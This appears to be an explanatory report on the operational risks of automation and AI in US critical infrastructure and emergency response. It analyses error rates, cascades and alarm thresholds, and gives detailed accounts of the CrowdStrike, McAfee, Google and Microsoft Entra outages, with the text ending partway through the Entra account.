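# Operational risks of AI in critical infrastructure and federal emergency response

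## Why these systems tolerate little error

In United States law, critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm the country, including power grids, water supply, telephone networks and hospitals. Local dispatchers, state offices and federal agencies handle emergency response. Both depend on software, and the organisations that run them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work on sign-in, device security, networks, public warnings and disaster response. One wrong change in any of these areas can stop a service for millions of people. Most of the large failures on record came from ordinary automation without AI, so they are relevant to AI only where an AI system would act through the same channels.

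### What counts as critical infrastructure

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The definition, in the US Code on GovInfo, covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It depends on how much harm a loss would cause, and officials have found it hard to turn into a list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a federal database of vital assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants. A stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021.

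The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress set up in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates protection across 16 sectors. Each sector also has a lead federal agency. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so federal plans often depend on whether the owners will pay for them.

In March 2025 the federal government ended the arrangements under which officials and companies had cooperated since 2006, and directed the states to take over most of the work of managing risks to critical infrastructure. On 26 October 2026 CISA published a strategy that, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, gives less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and more to adversaries and to the systems whose loss would do the most damage. Failures with no adversary behind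 them, such as faulty updates, therefore appear to lose priority unless they hit one of those systems.

### Who acts in an emergency

Emergency response often begins with a call to 911. The federal 911 programme's *National 911 Annual Report* defines a primary 911 centre as one that receives calls directly and a secondary centre as one that takes calls passed on by a primary centre. RCR Wireless News, citing a federal report on 2019, reported 5,373 centres, 4,622 of them primary. According to the County Commissioners Association of Pennsylvania's *911 Calls* (2026), centres across the country received 215.2 million calls in 2024. That is about 588,000 a day.

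Every state has an emergency management agency that coordinates the response when local crews cannot cope. In some states, the agency also issues public alerts or handles cybersecurity (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management*). Most of the incidents it deals with never receive federal support. The governor declares a state emergency, which frees state money and staff, allows the state to get help from other states, and puts its emergency plan into effect. Federal law requires the governor to put the plan into effect before asking for disaster aid.

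The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the help that the federal government sends. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) describes it as a sort of "concierge" for federal resources. Under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-aid law, a governor or tribal leader almost always has to request this help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies*. The President can sometimes declare an "emergency" without a request but can declare a "major disaster" only with one, according to FEMA's training page *Stafford Act*.

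FEMA can also refuse a state's request. Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026) reported that the agency denied the state's request for aid to individuals after those floods. A month earlier, the state's emergency chief had told legislators that Texas pays $37 million of a $1.9 billion emergency budget for 2027, about 2%, and that federal money covers the rest. A council appointed by President Trump wants to move still more responsibility to the states, though many of its proposals would require Congress to act, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026). If that happens, state and local offices will probably run more of the emergency software too, with whatever staff they can afford.

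FEMA runs the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which authorised federal, state and local officials use to send public alerts to mobile phones, radio and television. The National Weather Service, a separate agency, writes weather warnings and sends the most urgent ones to phones through the same system.

### The machines, and what makes some of them AI

An identity system checks who a user or program is and what it may access. When it fails, people with valid passwords cannot get into services that are still working. An endpoint is a laptop, server or other device that security software monitors and can block or isolate. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves, so a wrong OT command has physical effects.

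President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. That definition covers much older software, so it is more useful to distinguish systems that follow written rules from those that learn their behaviour. Ordinary automation follows a programmer's instructions, and an engineer can in principle read the code and work out what a given input will produce. An AI model gets its behaviour from training on data, and nobody can reliably tell from its parameters how it will respond to a new input. An AI agent is software that uses such a model to plan steps and carries them out with tools and access rights. Both ordinary software and AI agents can take automated actions, which are changes to a live system that no person approved individually.

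A failure of ordinary automation counts as evidence about AI when an AI system would have the same access rights and send its changes down the same path. The failure is then a fair guide to how many machines a wrong command would reach, how fast, and whether anyone could undo it. It does not show how often an AI system would issue a wrong command. A buggy script repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions recur, which gives testers a decent chance of catching it, while an AI agent may pass a thousand tests and then err on a case that looks much like the others. Some failures, such as a corroded cable that cuts power to a data centre, provide no evidence about AI.

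Nobody has good figures for how often AI will fail in these settings, so for now any calculation has to start from assumed numbers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, reviewed 17 AI risk assessments that lead agencies had written for the infrastructure sectors. CISA's guidance had asked the agencies to consider attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. All 17 assessments listed uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely the risks were, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm. The agencies had 90 days to write the assessments, and CISA promised fuller guidance for the next round.

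### What small error rates add up to

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right. It averages 10 errors a day, or 3,650 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, which is roughly one day every 60 years. To average one error a year, the agent would need to be about 99.99997% accurate.

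Whether ten errors a day are tolerable depends on the reach of each one, meaning the number of people or systems that a single action can affect (engineers also say "blast radius"). Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and makes ten errors. If each error locks out one employee, ten people are affected. If nine do that and the tenth changes a sign-in rule for 100,000 people, 100,009 are affected. The agent's accuracy is 99.9% in both cases, so an agency that knows only that figure knows rather little about its exposure.

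Availability, the share of time that a service is up, shrinks in a similar way. A service that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 9 hours a year. A dispatcher may need five such services at once: power, a network, sign-in, a map and a radio link. If they fail independently, all five are up 0.999⁵ of the time, or 99.5%, so the dispatcher can't do the task for about 44 hours a year, even though every supplier has delivered the 99.9% it promised.

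### How one failure becomes several

The calculation above assumes that the services fail independently, but they often share a dependency, which is a service, supplier or component that many systems need at once. Shared dependencies weaken backups most. If two independent services are each up 99.9% of the time and either can do the job alone, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If both also rely on a single sign-in service that is up 99.9% of the time, neither can be used for about 9 hours a year, a thousand times as long.

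CISA's CI Fortify initiative of May 2026 asks operators to plan for disconnecting operational technology (OT) from outside providers, telecommunications and business networks and running it alone. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) presents the initiative mainly as a defence against foreign attackers, though CISA said the same planning helps in routine system failures.

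Retries spread errors by adding load. A program that gets no response usually sends the request again. If each attempt fails with probability f, and programs keep trying until they succeed, the average request takes 1/(1 − f) attempts, or 2 when half of attempts fail and 10 when nine in ten fail. The load therefore rises when the service has the least spare capacity, which makes more attempts fail, and the service can stay down after the original fault is gone. 911 callers add load in the same way when they get no answer and dial again.

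An outage can also disable the tools engineers need to repair it. They may have to sign in through the identity system that has failed or send the fix over the network that is down. They may also have to visit machines one at a time, as many technicians did in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike security update left Windows computers crashing before they could download the correction. Time to repair matters as much as the rate of failure. A service that runs for 999 hours between faults and takes one hour to fix is up 99.9% of the time. If the same fault takes ten hours to fix because nobody can log in, availability drops to 99.0% and yearly downtime rises from 9 hours to about 87, even though faults are no more frequent.

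A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in systems that depend on the first one or share load with it. Let each failure cause R others on average. The first causes R more, those cause R², and so on, and as long as R is below 1 the expected total, counting the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, the expected total, counting the first, is 1/(1 − R) for R below 1. The total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. When R is near 1, small design choices can change the total greatly. If ten systems depend on each system, and each of the ten has a 9% chance of failing when it does, R is 0.9. Adding an eleventh with the same 9% chance raises R to 0.99 and the expected total to 100. Giving each of the original ten a fallback (a tested way to run without the automated part) that halves its chance of failure lowers R to 0.45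 and the total to just under 2. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and the cascade can continue until it runs out of connected systems.

Real networks are less uniform than this, and R changes as load shifts and operators step in. Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause no others. A minority of very large cascades raises the average to 10. An operator who has seen five faults in a row stay small has therefore learned little about R.

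### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why small faults cause serious accidents in some systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He sorted systems by two properties. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. Coupling is tight when steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so operators cannot pause the process to think. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix its problems. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system small faults will eventually combine into an accident that no single mistake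 explains. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, since each one adds more parts and interactions.

How tightly a system is coupled is partly a matter of choice. Aircraft in the air cannot wait, so the Federal Aviation Administration sometimes creates slack by holding flights on the ground, as it did in November 2026. An AI agent with access rights in several systems tightens coupling because it can link systems that nobody designed to work together and act within seconds.

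In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini objected that some organisations run the kind of system Perrow described yet hardly ever have a serious accident. They pointed to air traffic control and flight operations on US aircraft carriers. Crews there train constantly and check each other's work, and when the pace picks up, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant knowledge, regardless of rank.

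A good safety record proves less than one would like, because if a disaster comes on average once in 50 years, the chance of 20 years without one is about two in three. La Porte and Consolini's objection still weakens Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, since it gives a plausible reason why two systems with the same design could have different accident rates. But they attribute the good record to practised staff, so their account offers little comfort to an operator who automates in order to do without those staff.

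### When to act on an alarm

None of this settles whether software should act without waiting for a person. Doing nothing can be the expensive mistake. A false positive is a harmless event that a detector reports as a threat or emergency, and acting on it has a cost, C_wrong. Failing to act on a real emergency has a cost too, C_missed. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, acting costs (1 − p) × C_wrong on average and ignoring the alarm costs p × C_missed. Acting is cheaper when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

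p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

The probability p that an alarm is real is often lower than people expect. If a detector catches 99% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, on a network where one event in 10,000 is an intrusion, about 1% of its alarms are real. A million events would include 100 intrusions, and the detector would flag 99 of them along with 9,999 harmless events.

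Whether 1% is enough depends on what the action would do. Isolating one laptop by mistake might waste an hour of someone's work, while missing an intrusion might lose 500 hours. The threshold is then 1/501, or 0.2%, so the software should isolate the laptop. If the same alarm from the same detector could only be acted on by shutting off sign-in for 10,000 employees for an hour, C_wrong would be 10,000 hours and the threshold 95%, so the software should leave sign-in on.

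The rule can also be used to estimate the loss from refusing to automate. If 1,000 of those laptop alarms arrive in a day, isolating every machine wastes about 990 hours of work, while ignoring every alarm lets 10 intrusions through and loses 5,000 hours. A team that spends ten minutes checking each alarm uses about 167 hours, which is less than either, provided that the team judges correctly and the intruder does no damage in the meantime. Some hazards develop slowly enough to allow such checks, but earthquakes and malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine do not. In those cases, a delay for human approval can amount to a miss.

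The formula assumes that the action prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e, C_missed becomes e × C_missed and the threshold rises. The formula also treats C_wrong as fixed, although people who have had several false warnings may ignore the next one. It requires p to match how often alarms are real, and an AI model can fail this requirement without making any unusual mistake about the event itself. If a model reports 97% confidence in alarms that are real only half the time, it will clear the 95% threshold and shut 10,000 people out.

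## Endpoint security: the CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Security software on laptops and servers responds to alarms automatically. It stops programs, quarantines files and can disconnect a machine from the network. On 19 July 2024, a software defect in one such product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, crashed millions of Windows computers. Neither a false alarm nor a decision by an AI system caused the crash. The case is relevant to AI because Falcon's update channel reached millions of machines within minutes, and an AI system that sent its changes through the same channel would reach as many.

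### Why endpoint software runs in the kernel

Windows runs most programs in user mode, where a program can crash without crashing the computer. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and hardware, and code that runs there has almost no restrictions. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security companies put part of their products in the kernel. A kernel driver, a program that runs inside the kernel, can see every process start and every file change. It can load before ordinary programs, in time to catch malicious software that hides in the startup sequence. It may also handle heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder for an attacker with administrator rights to switch off.

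Pavel Yosifovich, who trains and consults on Windows architecture, told Channel Dive that a kernel driver can also stop a new process before it does anything, while a user-mode program learns of the process only afterwards. That may be too late if the process does its damage quickly.

Running security software in the kernel makes a machine less resilient. Kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can, so a bad memory read in a driver stops the whole machine.

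Endpoint software also has to keep up with attackers, and CrowdStrike does this with two kinds of update. The first is an occasional new version of the sensor, the Falcon program on each machine. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes how these versions go first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second is Rapid Response Content, small data files that specify which behaviour the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike updates these files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). In July 2024 they did not go out in stages, and customers had no comparable way to hold them back.

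CrowdStrike delivered Falcon's AI models by the slower route, as part of the sensor. It also put each new sensor through Microsoft's driver tests, together with the data files current at the time, but a file written later reached the approved driver without those tests. The company correctly stresses that the files are configuration data and not code, but data can still trigger an unnoticed fault in code.

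### How the 21st field crashed Windows

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect the misuse of named pipes, which are channels that programs use to pass data to one another. These rules compare patterns with fields that describe what a pipe is doing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between the file that defined the new rule type, which listed 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied values for only 20.

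Nobody noticed the missing value because every early rule, and all 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read that field. The new rule type passed a stress test on 5 March, and the four rules CrowdStrike sent out between then and 24 April all worked.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July the company released two more rules, aimed at pipes that attackers had begun using to control hacked computers. One contained a specific pattern for field 21. The Content Validator, a program that checks rules before release, assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values and passed the file. CrowdStrike relied on that result, the March stress test and the four earlier successes. It did not run each new rule in a working sensor before release, a step it added afterwards.

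The next time Windows reported pipe activity on a machine with the new file, the sensor prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, but the rule required it to use a 21st. The sensor read whatever was in memory just past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated it as an address. The code checked that this value was not zero, which programs often use to mark a missing value. The value passed the check, so the sensor tried to read from an invalid address. An ordinary error handler cannot catch this type of fault in the kernel, so Windows shut down with a blue error screen. Microsoft examined customers' crash reports and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had made an out-of-bounds read.

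A check that compared the requested position with the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later. A single test with a real pattern in field 21 would also have exposed the fault. Perrow's account of how small faults combine fits the case, but his claim that such accidents are inevitable does not fit well, because the missing safeguards were well known and easy to add.

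CrowdStrike states that Rapid Response Content is separate from the AI detection in its sensor. The company might want to protect the reputation of its AI, so its statement alone is not enough evidence, but the crash records support it. The machines failed while fetching a value from a list, before the sensor had determined whether the pipe was malicious.

The fault had been on customers' machines for 142 days before a rule triggered it. Four earlier releases had succeeded, but none of them used the field that exposed the fault, so they did not test it. An AI model writing detection rules would probably reach untested fields sooner because it could write many more rules. The same check on the length of the list would protect the machine whether a person or an AI model wrote the rule.

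### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike replaced the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that came online after that were safe. Computers that had already crashed still had the bad file on disk. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup, so many of them read the file again and crashed before they could download the good version.

The first remedy was to restart the computer so that the download might finish before the next crash. CrowdStrike recommended a network cable because it connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file by hand, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* reported. Machines with BitLocker disk encryption could also require a recovery key. An organisation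 that kept those keys on a crashed server had to repair the server first. Engineers could repair a virtual server in a cloud data centre by detaching its disk, connecting the disk to a healthy server, deleting the file and reattaching the disk to the original server.

On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced faster, automated repair techniques. The next day it added the bad file to a list of known threats on its commercial clouds, so that a machine with a good connection might recover by itself. Customers on its two government clouds had to ask for this.

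By 24 July more than 97% of Windows sensors were online compared with the week before the update, and by 29 July about 99% were, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation of about 1%. These percentages overstate the speed of the repair because they count all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. For instance, if a quarter of all sensors had gone down, 97% online would mean that 12% of the crashed machines were still out of service five days later.

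Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If all of them downloaded the file during the 78 minutes, an average of about 109,000 did so each minute.

The speed of repair depended on how fast people could work. At 15 minutes per device, repairing 8.5 million devices would take about 2.1 million hours, or a full year's work for roughly 1,060 people. The total would be about 0.7 million hours at five minutes per device and 8.5 million at an hour. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working on the recovery (Microsoft, 2024). At 15 minutes per device, they would have needed about 425 hours each to do it alone, so the customers' own staff must have done most of the work. If a staged rollout had stopped the file after the first 1% of those devices, repairs would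 have taken about 21,000 hours at the same rate.

### What stopped working

The failure affected under 1% of Windows machines, but it did a lot of harm because Falcon customers tend to run important services. Channel Dive lists airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets, government agencies and emergency services among those hit, and puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

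The Alaska State Troopers warned residents that many 911 centres in the state were not working correctly. The Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments. United Airlines was still warning of delays on Saturday, the day after the crash, and Delta Air Lines kept cancelling flights for days after its main competitors had recovered.

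These organisations do very different work and have no common owner, yet their systems failed within about an hour of each other. An ambulance service and a neighbouring hospital might each have relied on the other in an emergency. If both ran Falcon on Windows, they shared a dependency that neither could see by looking only at its own systems.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

Within three weeks CrowdStrike had corrected the field count and begun sending both that fix and the check on the list's length to older sensors. CrowdStrike now tests each new rule separately, and its tests put a specific pattern in every field. It also hired two outside companies to review its code.

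Most of those repairs guard against a repeat of the same mistake. CrowdStrike also began releasing rules to larger and larger groups of machines, pausing to watch for crashes or a surge of false alarms, which would limit the damage from other kinds of mistakes. Customers can now choose when and where new rules arrive. A 911 centre could therefore let other organisations receive new rules first, though it would wait longer for protection against new attacks.

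Microsoft announced its Windows Resiliency Initiative four months after the outage. Its new rules for security companies that work with it require all product updates to be gradual, use deployment rings and be monitored. Microsoft also built Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators remotely repair machines that cannot start. Testers were due to receive it in early 2025. If the tool had existed in July 2024, it might have removed much of the manual work, at least for machines that could still connect to a network.

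A larger project is to let security products work outside the kernel. Microsoft planned a private preview for July 2025 (Microsoft, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025) and released the platform for general use on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026 (Microsoft, *What's next*, 2026). Windows itself now does the sensitive work in the kernel and passes events to a security product in user mode, which can request that Windows block an action. The first version covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings), and the part of Windows that manages access to such resources.

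Adoption will take longer. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* gives a timetable for eight suppliers, with support in CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview in Microsoft's Defender both due in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike treats the platform as an addition to its kernel protections, and Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers. Falcon, the product that failed in 2024, will therefore keep at least some of the kernel access that made the failure so severe.

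CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* defends kernel access as a common industry practice and points out that older products interfered with the kernel in more dangerous ways. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, told Channel Dive that a product in user mode has the same privileges as the malicious software it is meant to stop, which gives that software a chance to disable the product first. Ransomware gangs already use tools built to disable endpoint security. The new platform also creates a shared dependency, because a defect in Microsoft's component could affect every supplier that uses it.

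Security vendors are still under pressure to release updates quickly. In late May 2026 Microsoft began sending updates for Defender's detection and response software separately from the monthly Windows updates, starting with Windows 10. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reported that the company expected to finish the change by autumn. Defender customers can now get improvements without waiting for the next Windows release, but a faulty update could reach them just as quickly.

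### McAfee's wrong detection in 2010

Moving software out of the kernel makes crashes less damaging, but it does not stop a security product from making the wrong decision. In April 2010, a virus-definition update from the antivirus company McAfee caused its software to misidentify svchost.exe as a virus. Windows XP used that file to run many of its background services. McAfee's software quarantined the file, moving it to where Windows could not run it, and affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

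The McAfee failure had a quite different cause from the July 2024 crash, though the two looked much alike to users. Falcon crashed before it finished its analysis, while McAfee's scanner finished, wrongly identified a file as a virus and quarantined it, as designed. A check on memory reads would not have prevented the McAfee failure. McAfee needed either to test its definitions against clean copies of every Windows version its customers used or to stop the scanner from quarantining files that Windows cannot run without.

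The McAfee case is a closer guide than the CrowdStrike case to what an AI detector might do wrong, although it was not an AI failure either, since the scanner was following a definition that the company had supplied. A model that classifies files can make the same mistake about svchost.exe, and engineers may find it harder to correct. They can delete a bad definition, but a model's error comes from its training, so they may have to add an exception for the file without knowing whether the model will misjudge similar ones.

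### What AI security products may do unasked

Endpoint products have three common ways to act on a detection. Killing a process stops a running program, and the user may lose unsaved work. Quarantining a file can disable every program that needs it, as happened to McAfee's customers. Isolating a device cuts it off from the network but usually leaves its connection to the security company open, so an administrator can release it remotely. A mistaken isolation is much easier to undo than the crash of July 2024, unless the product has also isolated the administrators' machines.

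Customers decide how much of this happens without approval. They can set Falcon's policy to report malicious activity or to block it. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature can contain devices and disable accounts by itself when its analysis indicates that an attack is under way. In April 2025 Microsoft released a preview of a tool for containing the network addresses of unknown devices, to keep attackers from spreading through them.

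In the same month, Microsoft released a rule that blocks commands to restart a computer in safe mode. This is a sensible defence because attackers use safe mode to get around security software, but technicians also relied on safe mode to repair machines in July 2024. The rule presumably leaves the recovery menu available to someone at the keyboard, but it could interfere with a repair script that restarts thousands of machines at once.

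AI agents are now taking over part of the decision. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in November that its customers can set each agent's autonomy anywhere from human approval to "fully autonomous execution". An agent can wait for an analyst to approve or reject its use of a sensitive tool, and analysts can stop an agent mid-task. The company also announced a detector that learns how a customer's own AI agents normally behave and flags departures from that behavior even when no agent has broken a rule. The company promises that the detector will deliver a verdict in seconds and provide a "kill switch" to shut the agent down.

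Unusual behaviour is weak evidence of an attack in an organisation that handles emergencies. During a hurricane, staff sign in from new places, work through the night and open files they rarely need. Software agents assisting them may behave just as oddly. A detector trained on ordinary weeks could raise more false alarms when a wrong shutdown would do the most harm.

The right setting also depends on the device. Isolating an office laptop by mistake might waste an hour, but isolating a dispatcher's workstation might delay an ambulance. An agency that applies one policy to both will be too slow to isolate the laptop or too quick to isolate the workstation.

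Buyers need error rates to choose such settings well. Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST publish counts of the harmless files that each product flags. These counts are a poor guide to wrongful isolation, because a product may isolate a device over a pattern of behaviour, such as an administrator's unusual but legitimate work at night, which a test on clean files does not cover. Independent rates of wrongful isolation do not appear to be public, so buyers have to rely on the supplier's claims and their own measurements.

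An agency could run the product in report-only mode and count the devices it would have isolated by mistake. Suppose it finds no mistakes on 10,000 devices over 30 days, or 300,000 device-days. If errors are independent, a standard statistical rule gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of 3 divided by 300,000, or one mistake per 100,000 device-days. An agency with 100,000 devices could therefore still see up to one wrongful isolation a day, which a help desk can handle.

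Errors on different devices may well not be independent, since every device runs the same model and many run the same programs. When a harmless program changes, the model may misjudge it everywhere at once. A product that wrongly isolates ten of 100,000 devices every day averages as many wrongful isolations as one that isolates all 100,000 on a single day in 10,000 (about 27 years) and makes no other mistakes. If the mass isolation is equally likely to fall on any of those days, a 30-day trial has a 0.3% chance of catching it.

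## Identity systems: two sign-in failures at Google and Microsoft

Disabling an account by mistake can do more harm than isolating a laptop, because the user loses every service that depends on the account and can't regain access by borrowing another machine. In December 2020, Google's sign-in service failed worldwide for 47 minutes, which Google traced to an automated quota system. In April 2025, Microsoft's Entra ID, the sign-in service that many companies and governments use, raised false alerts about stolen passwords, and customers' own policies then locked staff out. Microsoft traced the failure to a procedure for cancelling tokens. Neither company attributed any part of its failure to AI, but AI systems now score sign-in risk and could block accounts through the same policies.

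### How a sign-in works

To sign in, a user presents a credential, such as a password, a code from a phone or a smart card. If the identity system accepts the credential, it issues a token, a piece of data that the user's programs present to email, maps and other services in place of the credential. An access token typically lasts about an hour. A refresh token lasts longer and lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. Cancelling a refresh token doesn't change the password, but the user must sign in again.

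Many organisations add a risk score. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes two kinds in Entra ID. Sign-in risk is the estimated probability that the account's owner did not authorise a particular attempt, and Entra calculates it from hundreds of signals while the user waits. User risk is the estimated probability that someone else controls the account. Microsoft advertises these scores as based on AI and machine learning.

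The score has no effect until the customer writes an access policy that uses it. A policy might require a second factor when sign-in risk is medium, and require a new password or block the user when user risk is high. Users who pass the extra check clear the risk themselves. Users who are blocked usually have to wait for an administrator, because medium and high user risk do not expire.

Entra handles leaked passwords differently from its other signals. Microsoft collects stolen passwords from criminal forums, police seizures and other sources, and compares them with its customers' current ones. A match immediately sets user risk to high, because Microsoft treats it as "verified credential exposure" rather than an estimate. A customer's policy therefore acts on the alert as if it were certain. This is reasonable only if nothing except a real match can trigger the alert.

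### Why repair staff get locked out

Administrators must also sign in, usually through the same system and under stricter rules. Microsoft distinguishes user lockout, in which people cannot reach their applications, from administrator lockout, in which nobody can change the settings to restore access.

A rule meant to improve security can lock out administrators. Entra lets an organisation keep administrators' powers switched off until someone approves each use. If the organisation names no approvers, administrators whose powers are already on become the approvers. Microsoft warns that if every administrator's powers are off in that case, nobody can approve anyone and the organisation can no longer manage its own accounts.

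Similarly, if a supplier's support desk uses the sign-in service that has failed, customers can't report the failure there.

### Google, 14 December 2020

Google's User ID Service holds a unique identifier for every Google account and handles the tokens and cookies that keep people signed in. Google's incident report, which SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes at length, traces the failure to a change two months earlier. In October, engineers registered the service with a new system for managing quotas, which are limits on the resources a service may use. They left parts of the old system running, which reported the User ID Service's usage as zero.

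A grace period delayed the consequences until 14 December, when the quota software acted on the zero and cut the account database's storage allowance. Google keeps several copies of that database and uses a method called Paxos to make them agree, with one copy, the leader, coordinating changes. After the cut, the leader could not write, and within minutes most of the data the service read was out of date. The service rejects outdated data for security reasons, since it might, for instance, show an account as valid after an administrator had disabled it. Google could no longer verify its users, so it returned errors to almost everyone who was signed in or trying to sign in.

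Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a report of zero load for a single service. Such a report is hard to check because an abandoned service also has zero load, and a quota system is supposed to reclaim its capacity. Comparing the reported load with the User ID Service's traffic would have revealed the error, because the service was handling sign-ins for all of Google.

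GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), an incident report by a company that hosts software projects on Google's cloud, gives the times in UTC. The quota software made the cut at 11:43. Google's engineers had found the cause and a possible fix by 12:08, although the outage had also hit some of their internal tools, as IT World Canada reported. At 12:22 they switched off quota enforcement in one data centre. That helped, so at 12:27 they switched it off everywhere, and by 12:33 error rates were normal. The quota software had made its cut worldwide without first trying it in one place. Google later promised to review its quota automation to prevent it from making global changes quickly.

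Gmail, Calendar, Meet and YouTube all failed, and some people had no Gmail for about two hours, according to Fortune (2020). Google's public status page showed no problem for roughly the first half hour. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) reported that nearly all programs on Google's cloud could also no longer send measurements to its monitoring service. Customers therefore had less information about what was wrong.

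About 15% of requests to Google's cloud storage failed. GitLab's failure rate was much higher because almost all its requests required authentication. GitLab also could not open a support ticket, since Google's ticket system required a Google sign-in. GitLab's staff concluded that they needed a way to reach Google that did not depend on Google's services.

A fault in March 2020 had already disrupted many of Google's cloud services for three and a half hours. Google (2020) afterward called access management "a common dependency" of its cloud services. Google's *Incident affecting Admin Console* (2026) describes an incident of more than 25 hours in which corrupted account data stopped some customers from using their Google accounts to sign in to outside services.

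In June 2025 another automated quota change spread worldwide, this time in the system that manages requests to Google's programming interfaces. According to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, most regions recovered within two hours, but one took much longer because its quota database became overloaded. In a notice republished by Ventrata, Google promised to roll out such data in stages and to make the checks "fail open", which means letting requests through when the check itself breaks. This suits a quota check, where the usual result is some extra computer use, but Google can't use the same remedy for identity checks because it would let strangers in.

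### Microsoft Entra ID, April 2025

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs had been saving some users' refresh tokens instead of only information about the tokens. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens in case anyone had copied them. This should only have required the affected users to sign in again, but it also generated alerts that their credentials might have leaked, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025).

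One administrator, writing about his own Entra directory, discovered the block when he could not sign in to Teams on Saturday morning. His logs showed that an application called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared in the directory at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April and cancelled his refresh tokens at 05:01. Entra listed him as a risky user because of "leaked credentials", while Microsoft's service health page reported no problem. Microsoft's notice dates the alerts to Sunday 20 April, but the logs and other administrators' reports put the start on Saturday, so the notice is probably wrong by a day.

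Many administrators at first blamed the new application. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, one said the risk level of about half a dozen users had jumped from zero to high, although all of them had a second sign-in factor and none had suspicious sign-ins. Another got an error code for a sign-in that an access policy had blocked.

The effect of a false alert depended on the customer's policy. If the policy required a new password, a user could recover in minutes. If it blocked access, an administrator had to intervene, and Microsoft told customers to mark the affected users as safe, BleepingComputer reported. An Office 365 IT Pros writer suspected a false alert but changed his password because he couldn't be sure.

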